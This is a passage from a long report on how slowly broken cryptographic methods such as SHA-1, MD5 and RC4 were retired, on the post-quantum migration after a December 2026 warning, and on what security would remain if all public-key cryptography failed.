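| MD5 | 11 | 18 | 5 | 16 | 33 |
| SHA-1 | 12 | 8 (signatures), 25 (everything) | 0 | 12 | 21 |
| RC4 | 0 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 1024-bit RSA | – | 10 | – | 11 | 23 |

Some of these figures depend on what counts as an attack. If the first practical attack on MD5 was the forged certificate of 2008 rather than the bare collision of 2004, the authorities reacted within weeks instead of five years. The continued use of broken methods is harder to dispute. In every case, somebody was still using the method, or at least supplying it, nine or more years after the major vendors had dropped it.

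Not all of this leftover use is dangerous. Windows logins still use SHA-1, but inside HMAC, a keyed construction that collision attacks don't break.

### SHA-1, 2005 to 2030

A SHA-1 fingerprint has 160 bits. Finding a collision, two inputs with the same fingerprint, by hashing random inputs should take about 2^80 attempts, since each new input can match any earlier one. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang's team described a method that needed 2^69, about 2,000 times fewer but still too many to carry out in practice. A replacement, SHA-2, already existed. In March 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 as soon as practical, and to use only SHA-2 for signatures after 2010 (NIST, 2022).

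NIST later let them continue until the end of 2013. Even then, the ban was not always followed. The internet survey company Netcraft noticed that NIST's own website got a new certificate with a SHA-1 signature in January 2014, a few weeks after the ban took effect.

Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The first collision for full SHA-1*, blamed much of the industry's reluctance to abandon SHA-1 on the lack of an actual collision. Meanwhile, the expected cost of producing one was falling. In 2012 Schneier published an estimate of $700,000 by 2015 and $173,000 by 2018, which he thought a criminal group could afford. In October 2015, Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin reported a collision in SHA-1's core component in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*. It took ten days on 64 graphics chips, and they projected that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000. Certification authorities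 and browser makers were then voting on whether to allow new SHA-1 certificates for another year. The researchers urged them to reject the proposal, and its sponsors withdrew it.

The full SHA-1 collision came in February 2017, with two PDF files that had different contents but the same hash. Producing them took 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-chip time, or about 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations. That was about four times the best theoretical estimate, partly because the attack ran inefficiently on graphics chips.

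Chrome had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates a month earlier, but Stevens and colleagues noted that SHA-1 was still common in software signatures and still used in up to 10% of credit card payment systems. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin demonstrated a kind of collision that is more useful to attackers, because they can choose the beginnings of the two files separately. NIST cited their work when it announced in December 2022 that SHA-1 would be phased out of all applications by 31 December 2030, 25 years after Wang's attack and 20 years after the first deadline.

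### MD5 and the rogue certificate authority

Wang and Hongbo Yu published the first MD5 collisions in 2004. The colliding strings were gibberish, so a forger could do little with them. In 2007 Marc Stevens found a way to take any two documents and compute a block of gibberish to add to each so that their MD5 fingerprints match. Flame's forged Microsoft signature relied on this kind of collision, which Leurent and Peyrin later achieved for SHA-1.

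Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008), in *MD5 considered harmful today*, tried this on a real certification authority. They collected about 30,000 certificates from authorities that Firefox trusted. About 9,000 had MD5 signatures, and nearly all of those came from one brand, RapidSSL.

To make the fingerprints match, the team had to know the whole beginning of its certificate before RapidSSL signed it, including the serial number and the start time. Both were easy to predict because RapidSSL issued each certificate exactly six seconds after the buyer's last click and numbered certificates in order. On a Thursday, the team would buy a certificate to see the current number and pick a target about 1,000 higher. It then computed the collision on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, and on Sunday night it bought more certificates until the counter reached the target. The first three attempts failed because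 the timing was slightly off or another customer took the number. The fourth succeeded, by which time the team had spent $657 on certificates.

RapidSSL signed a certificate for an ordinary website, but the signature was also valid for a second, rogue certificate. The rogue certificate made the researchers a certification authority that every common browser accepted, so they could have impersonated any website. To prevent misuse, they had given it an expiry date in 2004.

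VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, moved the brand to SHA-1 within four hours of the demonstration, according to IT World Canada's *Rogue SSL certificate exploit puts VeriSign on the spot*. Four years of published warnings had not prompted the change. The fix was quick because a handful of companies could make it alone. About 14% of the web's certificates had weak signatures at the time, as Softpedia's *Weak Signatures in 14 percent of All SSL Certificates* reported from a Netcraft survey, but their owners could keep them because the attack creates a new certificate and does not affect existing ones. However, the hasty move was to an algorithm that already had a published theoretical attack, so certificate authorities had to move again within a decade.

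### MD5 in RADIUS, 2024

RADIUS is a protocol from 1991 that lets a router or Wi-Fi access point check with a central server whether to admit a user. Broadband providers, universities and some industrial sites depend on it. In the older form of the protocol, the server protects its answer with an MD5 fingerprint, computed from the answer followed by a secret that the two machines share.

DeKok (2026), in *Deprecating Insecure Practices in RADIUS*, traces the first worry about MD5 on the protocol's mailing list to 1996. In 2000 the protocol's designers added a better check based on HMAC, but left it optional for most logins. DeKok, who leads the most widely used RADIUS server program, in 2023 called it a testament to the protocol's design that nobody had found a way to forge the server's replies, but somebody found one within a year.

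*RADIUS/UDP Considered Harmful*, by Goldberg, Haller and colleagues, describes an attack that requires a position on the network between the device and the server. The attacker tries to log in with a made-up password and intercepts the device's request. The attacker uses the request to predict the server's refusal and acceptance messages, then computes a piece of gibberish for each that makes the two collide. The refusal's piece goes into the request, in a field that the server must copy into its reply. The server refuses the login, but the fingerprint on its refusal is also valid for the acceptance, which the attacker sends to the device instead. The shared secret gives no protection because it is hashed last, after the two messages have already collided.

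The computation took just under five minutes on about 2,000 old processor cores and four graphics chips. Most devices time out after 30 to 60 seconds by default, but an attacker with better hardware could finish much faster. Goldberg and colleagues argue that when nobody has published an attack on a protocol that uses MD5, the most likely reason is that few cryptographers have looked, which was plainly true of RADIUS.

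CERT/CC warned 86 vendors, and the main ones issued patches. Removing the old form has gone more slowly. DeKok's document, which would officially retire it, had a target date of January 2024 but was still a draft in July 2026. DeKok expects the old form to stay in wide use for many years.

### Where the time goes

Much of the delay comes from the need to stay compatible with older machines. In *RADIUS/UDP vulnerable to improved MD5 collision attack*, Goldberg, Haller and colleagues explain that patching only the devices doesn't stop the attack, while requiring the better check on the server locks out any device too old to send it. SHA-1 had the same problem. Some certificate authorities took a certificate off browsers' trusted lists, so that browser rules no longer applied to it, and kept using it to issue SHA-1 certificates to old systems.

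Some of that old equipment has no update to install. CISA's *Siemens SIPROTEC and SICAM*, an advisory on equipment that protects and monitors electricity networks, recommended workarounds for the products that still lacked a fix for the RADIUS flaw. Utilities expect such equipment to last for decades. In June 2026, more than two years after the researchers reported the flaw, CISA (2026) was still issuing advisories about affected industrial network switches. Every version of the affected Schneider Electric models is vulnerable if its owner uses RADIUS without enforcing the better check, according to 1898 & Co.'s *Schneider Electric Modicon and Connexium Managed Switches RADIUS Protocol Authentication Forgery Vulnerability*. Nobody has confirmed an attack on these models.

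System owners often don't know what still depends on an old cryptographic method. Windows networks log users in with Kerberos, which in its RC4 mode turns a password into a key with one quick hash. An attacker who gets an encrypted login ticket can therefore test password guesses very fast, a technique known as Kerberoasting. The slower AES mode has been available since Windows Server 2008 (heise online, *Microsoft Sweeps RC4 Remnants from Kerberos*), but Windows kept RC4 as a default for accounts with no explicit setting. In January 2026, Microsoft's Will Aftring acknowledged in *What is going on with RC4 in Kerberos?* that many customers still depended on RC4.

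Microsoft therefore removed the default in steps. According to Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4*, the January 2026 update let administrators check for warnings but blocked nothing, and the April update started blocking but let administrators undo it. The July update removed that option, as Microsoft announced in *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026). The July update came 18 years after RC4's replacement first shipped, and administrators can still choose to allow RC4.

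Keeping the old default suited Microsoft, which avoided breaking customers' software, and its customers, who avoided checking their old accounts. But it also harmed people who had no say in the settings. In 2024, attackers used Kerberoasting to get into the network of Ascension, an American hospital company. The breach disrupted 140 hospitals and exposed the medical records of 5.6 million patients, according to *Microsoft will finally kill obsolete cipher that has wreaked decades of havoc*. RapidSSL's MD5 signatures were a clearer example of this, because they put every website at risk, including those of its competitors' customers.

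### What made removal faster

Public demonstrations brought the most sudden changes, but only where a few companies were in control. One led RapidSSL to change its practices in an afternoon, and another ended the plan to extend SHA-1. The RADIUS demonstration was just as convincing and led to patches, but thousands of network owners still had to install them at both ends.

Browser deadlines put direct pressure on site owners, because a site that ignores one loses visitors. Google announced in September 2014 that Chrome would show increasingly severe warnings for SHA-1 certificates, and Chrome rejected them completely in January 2017, about 28 months later. Mozilla found that the share of Firefox's encrypted connections that relied on SHA-1 certificates fell from 3.5% to 0.8% between May and October 2016. Browser deadlines weren't the only cause, since certificate authorities had agreed to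 stop issuing these certificates in January 2016 and the old ones were expiring. But browser makers had pushed for that agreement too.

Compliance rules have the weakest record of getting broken cryptography retired. NIST's first deadline for SHA-1 slipped by three years, and its own website still used SHA-1 after the second. The 2030 deadline carries a stronger penalty: the US government won't buy cryptographic modules that still use SHA-1 after that date. NIST gave companies eight years' notice and warned them that applications for approval tend to pile up before a deadline. It is too early to measure the effect of the 2030 deadline.

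### What carries over to a sudden public-key break

All five methods weakened gradually, and owners usually had a replacement ready. People therefore spent much of the time in the second table waiting, and they would wait less if attackers were computing private keys. Google's deadline for P-256 is already about an eighth as long as the one it set for SHA-1, although the P-256 deadline covers only the authorities. But fear of attack wouldn't do much to speed up the replacement for a power-station relay with no update, or for an owner who doesn't know which machines use the old method.

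A public-key break would also require more work than a hash collision did. Once certificate authorities stopped signing with MD5, nobody could use the published attack to get a new forgery, and websites could keep their existing certificates until they expired. But an attacker who can compute private keys can use any key already in service, so owners would have to replace all of them, and every device would have to stop accepting the old method. Estonia had one authority in charge and a sound alternative already on the cards' chips, yet almost five months after suspending its ROCA-affected cards, it still had about a third of them to renew.

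So the intervals are probably far too long for browsers and large websites, which could drop a broken method within months if its replacement were ready. For routers, payment terminals and industrial equipment, a decade or more is a realistic guess. Owners can sometimes protect such equipment without changing it by sending its traffic through an encrypted tunnel, as some already do with RADIUS. After a public-key break, that would work only if the tunnel didn't depend on the broken method.

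## Migration to post-quantum cryptography

When the NSA issued its warning in December 2026, governments and companies were already replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography because a large enough quantum computer would break both. Their progress is the best evidence of how fast the world can replace its public-key cryptography in a planned migration.

### What Shor's algorithm does

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described a fast way for a quantum computer to factor numbers by finding a repeating pattern. For example, 3233 is a toy RSA number whose primes are 61 and 53. When successive powers of 3 are divided by 3233, the remainders repeat every 260 steps, so 3^260 leaves a remainder of 1. 3^130 leaves 794, and squaring 3^130 gives 3^260, so 794² − 1 is a multiple of 3233. It factors into 793 × 795. Since 793 is 13 × 61 and 795 is 15 × 53, both primes are easy to extract. For a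 real key, the pattern would take a number of steps hundreds of digits long to repeat, and finding that number is the only part an ordinary computer can't do quickly.

A quantum computer can put its qubits into a combination of many exponents and compute all the remainders in one run. Reading the qubits then would give just one remainder, at random. Before reading the qubits, Shor's algorithm applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the contributions from wrong answers mostly cancel out. The reading then gives a number from which an ordinary computer can usually work out how often the pattern repeats.

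The same idea breaks Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography. In the toy exchange, the eavesdropper wants the secret exponent x for which 5^x leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. The quantum computer computes the remainder of 5^a × 17^b for many values of a and b. The remainder stays the same whenever b rises by 1 and a falls by 7, so the secret exponent is 7.

Longer keys hardly help against a quantum computer, because the number of steps it needs grows roughly with the cube of the key's length. Doubling an RSA key from 1024 to 2048 bits makes the quantum computation about eight times longer, while the number field sieve, a classical method, takes a billion times longer. Elliptic-curve keys are shorter than RSA keys, so a smaller quantum computer could break them.

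Estimates of the quantum hardware needed to break public-key cryptography have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, cut this to under a million qubits running for less than a week, assuming the same qubit error rate. In February 2026 researchers at the company Iceberg Quantum brought the figure below 100,000, but their design needs links between distant qubits, which are hard to build. In March 2026 Google estimated that breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography would take under 500,000 qubits and a few minutes. No publicly known machine can run any of these computations. But most of the reduction came from better algorithms and error correction, so the estimates can fall a great deal further without better hardware.

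### The competition and the standards

The NSA's advice changed as the quantum threat became more plausible. SMBlog recounts that the agency urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005. Ten years later, it told those who hadn't moved not to spend much on the switch and to prepare instead for quantum-resistant methods, though no standard for them existed.

In December 2016 NIST asked cryptographers to propose post-quantum schemes, and it received 82. It published them, invited attacks on them and dropped the weaker ones over several rounds. Two schemes that had reached the later rounds, SIKE and Rainbow, were broken in 2022, before they were widely used. In August 2024 NIST issued its first three standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. It has also chosen a fourth scheme, FN-DSA, but has not yet issued the standard. In March 2025 it chose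 HQC as a backup for ML-KEM, with a final standard planned for about 2027.

| Method (smallest version) | Purpose | What its security relies on | Public key, in bytes | Reply or signature, in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves, for comparison | Both | Discrete logarithms | 32 to 64 | 32 to 64 |
| ML-KEM | Key exchange | Structured lattices | 800 | 768 |
| HQC | Key exchange | Error-correcting codes | about 2,200 | about 4,400 |
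| ML-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| FN-DSA | Signatures | Structured lattices | 897 | 666 |
| SLH-DSA | Signatures | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 |

SLH-DSA makes the most cautious assumption because its security depends only on a sound hash function. To sign a single bit, you could publish the hashes of two secret random numbers, then reveal the first number for a 0 or the second for a 1. A forger would have to reverse the hash to sign the other bit. SLH-DSA combines a vast number of keys that work on this principle, so one public key can verify signatures on many messages. Its signatures are large and slow to make.

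### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca gave a simple rule for when to start migrating. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old method. If

x + y > z

then the owner is already too late to protect everything.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 10 years, its migration takes 5 years, and its current encryption is broken in 12 years. The privacy period and the migration add up to 15 years, 3 more than the time until the break. Anyone who had saved copies of the encrypted records sent in the last three years of the migration could then read them while they should still be private. A record sent in year 4 should stay private until year 14 but becomes readable in year 12.

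| Situation | Secrecy needed (x) | Migration (y) | Break (z) | Years of traffic exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant break | 10 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Nearer break | 10 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Break today | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Break today, emergency migration | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

If the break comes today, finishing the migration in one year instead of five protects four more years of traffic, but not the ten years of traffic that eavesdroppers may already have.

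The rule also shows that some official deadlines can do little to protect long-lived secrets. If an agency moves its key exchange at the end of 2030 and its data must stay secret for 25 years, the old method has to remain unbroken until the end of 2055. The least reliable term in the inequality is z, which owners have to guess. A secret break makes their guess even less reliable, because z may already be zero for whoever has the break while everyone else plans for a date in the 2030s.

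### Inventory, then key exchange

An organisation first has to find out where it uses public-key cryptography. In its December guidance, the NSA asks operators to record which methods each system uses to agree on keys, make signatures and issue certificates. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and a G7 working group recommended a similar inventory, followed by a map of which systems depend on which (Vance, 2026, *CISA, G7 Urge Organizations to Begin Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*). The US aviation regulator has to do this for air traffic control, where it expects problems with old equipment, compatibility and suppliers.

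*CISA Identifies Technologies Ready for PQC Transition in Product Categories List* (Collins, 2026) describes an official list of the kinds of products an owner can buy, covering cloud services, web software, networking equipment and device security. Some categories support the new standards now and others are only likely to, so a buyer still has to ask each supplier whether its product does.

Key exchange usually comes first because attackers can record traffic now and may be able to decrypt it later. It is also the easier half of the migration, since two computers can use a new method as soon as both support it and keep using the old one with everybody else. Most websites have switched to a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768. The browser and server carry out an elliptic-curve exchange and an ML-KEM exchange side by side, then derive the session keys from both secrets with a hash-based procedure,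 so an eavesdropper needs both secrets. The browser sends 1,216 bytes for the exchange instead of 32. These fit in one network packet but leave little room for the rest of the browser's first message. When Chrome introduced hybrids, some connections failed because older network equipment assumed that the whole message would fit in a single packet.

### Why signatures lag

For years, migrating signatures seemed less urgent than migrating key exchange, because an attacker can record an encrypted session today and read it in 2035 but can't use a signature forged in 2035 to impersonate a bank in 2026. System owners therefore put off migrating signatures, which is also harder than migrating key exchange.

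Migration is difficult partly because post-quantum signatures and keys are large. Connecting to a website typically involves about five signatures and two public keys, counting the certificates and the proofs that they appear in public logs. With P-256, these take up roughly 450 bytes. An ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes and a public key is 1,312, so the total would rise to 14,724 bytes for every new connection.

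Chrome's solution is the Merkle Tree Certificate. A certification authority arranges a large batch of certificates in a tree of hashes and signs only the top, instead of signing each certificate. The browser can get the signed top in advance. A website then sends a short chain of hashes that connects its certificate to the top. For a batch of about a million certificates, the chain has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Google says that testing between different companies' software has begun, that Chrome and certification authorities should be ready very early in 2027, and that most other major browsers plan to support the new certificates.

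A new signature method protects nobody until programs stop trusting the old one. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, explains this with root certificates, which browsers and other programs trust without further proof. Adding a post-quantum root prepares a program for the change, but if an attacker can forge certificates under the old root, every program that still trusts it is exposed, including those that already have the new one. The benefit comes only when the owner removes the last old root, which cuts off anything that hasn't upgraded. Upgrading key exchange, by contrast, makes each upgraded pair of computers safer at once.

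Hardware adds to the delay. A TPM is a chip that stores a device's private key so that thieves can't copy it. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256. Owners worried about P-256 could switch to RSA, but it signs much more slowly. They could also store a stronger key on disk, where it is easier to steal. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, the P-256 key in the chip is still the safer choice, but the public doesn't know what a break costs.

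Signatures on long-lived devices should arguably have been migrated first. In Mosca's inequality, x for such a device is the number of years it will rely on the key in its chip. A power-station relay that will run for 20 years needs a post-quantum signature method when it leaves the factory.

Signatures on the web can change quickly when few companies are involved. Hurst counted 340 certificates for certificate authorities with P-256 keys that Chrome will stop trusting in March 2027. They belong to eight companies, three of which issued nearly all the affected website certificates. Google's own authority accounts for the largest share. According to Garrett, authorities need to switch by mid-December 2026, because certificates they issue later could still be in use at the March deadline. However, they are switching to larger elliptic curves or RSA, which every browser already accepts, rather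 than to post-quantum signatures.

### Adoption, deadlines and cost

By December 2026, 73% of human connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum key exchange, up from 52% a year earlier. Martin reports that about 70% of internet traffic in Britain uses it. These figures don't cover signatures, which public websites have barely begun to migrate, or private networks and industrial equipment, which nobody can measure from outside.

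| Who | What they must replace | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | Methods in newly bought equipment | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Key exchange in their most important systems | 31 December 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Signatures in their most important systems | 31 December 2031 |
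| British organisations | The highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| British organisations | Everything else | 2035 |
| US federal agencies | Everything else | 2035 |

The federal dates come from an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. It gave each agency 30 days to name someone to lead its migration and 90 days to submit a plan (Skadden, 2026). It also calls for a trial migration by the end of 2027 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*). The 2030 and 2031 dates don't cover national security systems, which follow the NSA's rules (Digital Watch, *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*). Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the order moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. But Matishak and Martin report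 that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, which fits better with the order's separate dates for important systems.

On 2 December the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the migration immediately. It told them to make an inventory, modernise the systems that issue their certificates, move to TLS 1.3 and decide what to do about equipment that nobody can patch. Neither the NSA nor the eight technology companies that backed the call in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* set a new date for finishing.

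Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) knew about the discovery but kept its timetable. It asked for urgent action in line with the existing dates, which its technology chief said "aren't optional", but it still recommends a measured approach for most users. The NCSC and the NSA differ less than they seem to, because the NSA was addressing people who guard military secrets and the NCSC was addressing everyone.

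Anthropic and OpenAI know what the attack can do, and they moved their own migrations forward by several years, with critical systems due to finish first. This strongly suggests that they take the attack seriously, but it is weaker evidence that others could migrate as fast, because both companies are young, employ many skilled engineers and own few twenty-year-old machines.

Federal agencies have missed security deadlines before. The White House ordered them to adopt DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the records that turn website names into network addresses, by December 2009. The agencies had guidance, a trial network to practise on and a deadline for their plans, but nearly 17 years later, Hurst notes, NIST can still find federal domains without the signatures.

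In 2024 the White House's cyber office estimated that migrating the federal government's priority systems, excluding national security systems, would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. That is less than the White House's figure for the damage done by NotPetya, but it is a rough estimate for one government and assumes the work takes ten years. CISA and the G7 group advise organisations to save money by adding post-quantum methods when they replace old equipment. An owner who must finish in a year can't wait for those replacements, so an emergency migration would probably cost considerably more.

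### Depending on structured lattices

ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA all use structured lattices, so one good attack could weaken key exchange and most new signatures at once. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 is far too slow to be such an attack, and the NCSC agrees (Woollacott, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, 2026). But the result weakens the case for relying on a single family of schemes. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey also told ABC News that AI may find further weaknesses in future schemes (*Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

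SLH-DSA is a finished alternative for signatures. It suits software updates well because a few extra kilobytes hardly matter in a large file, and the key a chip uses to check them may be impossible to change. NIST will have no finished alternative for key exchange until HQC is ready. Like ML-KEM, HQC uses a repeating pattern to keep its keys short, so the two differ less than one might hope. FrodoKEM avoids such patterns, but its keys are much larger.

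Hybrids pair ML-KEM with an elliptic curve so that if somebody broke ML-KEM, the curve would still protect the session until a large quantum computer arrived. But if Valsorda is right that 256-bit curves are weak, the hybrid that most of the web uses depends mainly on ML-KEM. It is still much better than the curve alone, and an attacker must still break both. To restore a strong backup, designers could pair ML-KEM with a larger curve for now, and later with HQC, which would also resist quantum computers.

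Cryptographic agility, the ability to swap methods without rebuilding a system, is useful whichever method fails, provided there is a sound one to switch to. Britain's NCSC, in *Cryptographic agility* (2026), wants organisations to make it part of their migration, because cryptography is changing faster than they are used to. Hurst suggests that before signing a contract, buyers ask the supplier to demonstrate how to change the method a device uses to check its own software, since the change may require replacing the circuit board. Agility also has to include turning old methods off, because a device that accepts ten kinds of signature is only as safe as the weakest.

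### A poor guide to a sudden break

The post-quantum migration began with unusually long warning. Shor published his quantum factoring algorithm 30 years before NIST issued the first post-quantum standards, and NIST took almost eight years after asking for proposals to choose and write them. By contrast, an AI system could find a practical attack on a method that nobody had planned to replace.

Shor's algorithm is also public, so designers could check every candidate against it. Outsiders can't check candidates against the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding. The companies say the new standards rely on different mathematics, but operators can't verify this themselves.

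Preparing for a known threat can leave people less ready for an unknown one. Hurst, who founded Google's certification authority, recalls that it chose P-256 over P-384 because the smaller curve made websites faster and experts agreed that a quantum computer would break both at about the same time. This was sensible as long as quantum computers were the only danger. If the new attack runs on ordinary computers and affects only the smaller curves, P-384 would have been the better choice.

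Even so, the years of preparation have helped. Many organisations had started to inventory their cryptography, browsers could already use ML-KEM, and the NSA had a standard to direct people to. If the same weaknesses had been found in 2015, there would have been no standard to move to. Even in April 2024, when Yilei Chen's paper briefly seemed to threaten lattice cryptography, NIST had not yet chosen a backup for ML-KEM.

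## Security if all public-key cryptography fails

In December 2026 people could move to better cryptographic methods, so *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) mainly advised ordinary users to keep their software up to date. That advice would be useless if every known way for strangers to agree on a secret had failed, including the post-quantum standards.

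How much of public-key cryptography could be replaced depends on what else had failed. If some functions were still easy to compute but hard to reverse, as in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt, AES and hash functions could keep working. In a worse case, computers could quickly solve any problem whose answer is easy to check, and no cipher that relies on a hard problem would be safe.

### Signatures that need only a hash function

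Digital signatures would remain possible as long as there were still one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. John Rompel proved in 1990 that any such function is enough to build them. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport devised the simplest method in about 1975. He proposed it on the spot when Whitfield Diffie described the problem of signing a document to him, according to Lamport's note on *Constructing Digital Signatures from a One Way Function* (2010).

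Suppose the message's fingerprint has only three bits. The signer picks three pairs of random secret numbers and publishes the hash of each number. If the fingerprint is 101, the signer reveals the second number of the first pair, the first number of the second pair and the second number of the third. Anyone can hash these three numbers and compare the results with the published hashes. To sign 100 instead, a forger would have to reverse the hash of the third pair's first number.

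A real fingerprint has 256 bits, so the signer needs 512 secret numbers. If each number and each hash takes 32 bytes, the public key is 16,384 bytes long and a signature is 8,192.

The signer can safely use such a key only once. A second signature reveals both numbers in about half of the pairs, because two fingerprints differ in about half of their bits. After four signatures, only about 32 pairs still have an unrevealed number. A forger then needs a message whose fingerprint matches the earlier ones in those 32 places. Finding one takes about 2^32 attempts, or minutes on a laptop.

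Ralph Merkle's hash trees let one short public key cover many messages. The signer makes 1,024 one-time keys and hashes each down to 32 bytes. Hashing these values in pairs gives 512 new ones, and repeating this leaves a single value after ten rounds. The signer publishes only that value, as the public key. Each signature must contain enough to recompute it from one of the one-time keys: the 256 revealed numbers, the hashes of the 256 numbers that stay secret, and one neighbouring hash from each of the ten levels, for a total of 16,704 bytes. A tree for about a million messages has ten more levels, which add only 320 bytes to each signature.

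The signer still has to remember which keys are used up, and could easily lose track after restoring a computer from an old backup. NIST's SLH-DSA has so many keys that the signer can pick them at random without keeping a record.

Phone makers could therefore keep signing updates, and certification authorities could keep signing certificates. A certificate would still show customers that they had reached their bank. But the browser and the bank would have no way to agree on a secret key, so an eavesdropper could read the customer's password.

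### Keys from a trusted server

Symmetric encryption would still protect anyone who already shared a key. If every pair among 1,000 users had its own key, they would need 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 keys, and adding one more user would require another 1,000. If each user instead shared a key with a central server, 1,000 keys would be enough, and a new user would need just one. In *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography*, Hellman calculated that a million subscribers would need almost 500 billion pairwise keys and judged the cost prohibitive.

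Needham and Schroeder, in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, showed in 1978 how such a server can connect two users. Suppose Alice wants to talk to Bob:

1. Alice sends the server both names and a fresh random number.
2. The server makes a session key and sends it to Alice, encrypted with Alice's own key. The reply repeats the random number, so nobody can pass off an old reply as new. It also contains a ticket, which is the session key and Alice's name encrypted with Bob's key.
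3. Alice can't read the ticket, but forwards it to Bob, who can.
4. Bob encrypts a random number with the session key and sends it to Alice, who subtracts one and sends it back encrypted. This shows Bob that Alice has the session key.

In 1981 Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco pointed out that, in the Needham-Schroeder protocol, a thief with an old session key could resend Bob the old ticket and pose as Alice. O'Reilly's *The Needham-Schroeder Protocol* explains that Kerberos, the login system MIT built on this protocol, puts a time limit on each ticket. Steiner, Neuman and Schiller write in *Kerberos* that MIT needed a central service because a workstation can't be trusted to identify its own user to the network.

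Mobile phones are the best evidence that shared keys can work for billions of people. When a phone connects, the network sends a random number. The SIM card uses this number and a secret key it shares with the operator to compute a reply that proves the card is genuine and a session key that encrypts the call. *Cryptography after the Aliens Land* (Schneier, 2018) cites the GSM mobile standard as a system that distributes keys at scale with only symmetric cryptography. Customers already get their SIM keys from a shop or by post, and Schneier suggests that shops could register people for other services the same way.

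However, SIM keys protect only the link between the phone and the network, so the operator can listen to the call. Any server that hands out session keys can likewise read every conversation and impersonate every user, and so can anyone who breaks into it. In 2015 The Intercept reported, citing leaked documents, that British and American intelligence agencies had broken into the SIM maker Gemalto to steal keys in bulk. Gemalto said that an attack had probably happened but that it could not have led to a massive theft of keys.

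Schneier's partial remedy is for two users to get a piece of their session key from each of five servers. If there were an independent 10% chance that an attacker controlled each server, the chance that the attacker controlled all five would be one in 100,000. But these probabilities wouldn't be independent if one government could give orders to all five operators.

Old conversations would also be less safe. Someone who recorded Alice's traffic and later stole Alice's long-term key could decrypt the server's old replies and then the sessions. Alice and the server could limit the damage by replacing the key with its hash every night and deleting the old one. The thief couldn't compute earlier keys from the stolen one, but could compute all the later ones.

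### Merkle's puzzles

Strangers could still agree on a secret without a server, but the secret would not be very safe. According to *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* (Barak and Mahmoody, 2008), Merkle proposed the idea for a course project at Berkeley in 1974, and the instructor rejected it. The best-known version appeared in Merkle's *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels* (1978).

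Alice sends Bob a million puzzles. Each is a short message containing a random serial number and a strong key. Alice encrypts each message with a deliberately weak key, so that opening it takes about a million tries. Bob picks one puzzle at random, opens it and sends back the serial number. Alice looks up the strong key that goes with that number, and the two now share it.

Alice and Bob have each done about a million steps. An eavesdropper has seen the serial number but doesn't know which puzzle it came from, so they must open about 500,000 puzzles on average to find it. If a computer makes a million tries a second, Bob needs one second and the eavesdropper needs about six days, or eight minutes with 1,000 computers.

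In general, with n puzzles, each user does about n steps and the eavesdropper does about n²/2. To make the eavesdropper do 2^127 steps, roughly the work of guessing an AES-128 key, Alice would have to send 2^64 puzzles. At 32 bytes each, that is about 590 billion gigabytes for a single key. Merkle acknowledged that realistic security would take substantial resources, and *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) concludes that the puzzles are probably impractical, partly because they require so much data.

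Faster computers help the users more than the eavesdropper. If everyone's computers became 1,000 times faster, Alice and Bob could use 1,000 times as many puzzles in the same time. The eavesdropper would need a million times as many steps, so the attack would take 1,000 times as long as before. But Alice would also have to send 1,000 times as much data.

### Why hashes alone can't do much better

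In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed that any key agreement built from a hash function alone has limited security. They modelled the hash function as a perfectly random function whose values anyone can look up but nobody can analyse. If Alice and Bob each look up n values, an eavesdropper can find their key with roughly n^6 lookups, however Alice and Bob design their messages.

Barak and Mahmoody proved that an eavesdropper in this setting never needs more than a constant multiple of n² lookups, so Merkle's quadratic advantage is the best that anyone can get from a hash function alone. They give the example of a protocol that takes 10^9 operations to run and 10^54 to break, which would be secure enough for many purposes. The earlier limit allowed such a protocol, but their proof rules it out, because for n = 10^9 the eavesdropper needs at most 10^18 lookups times the constant.

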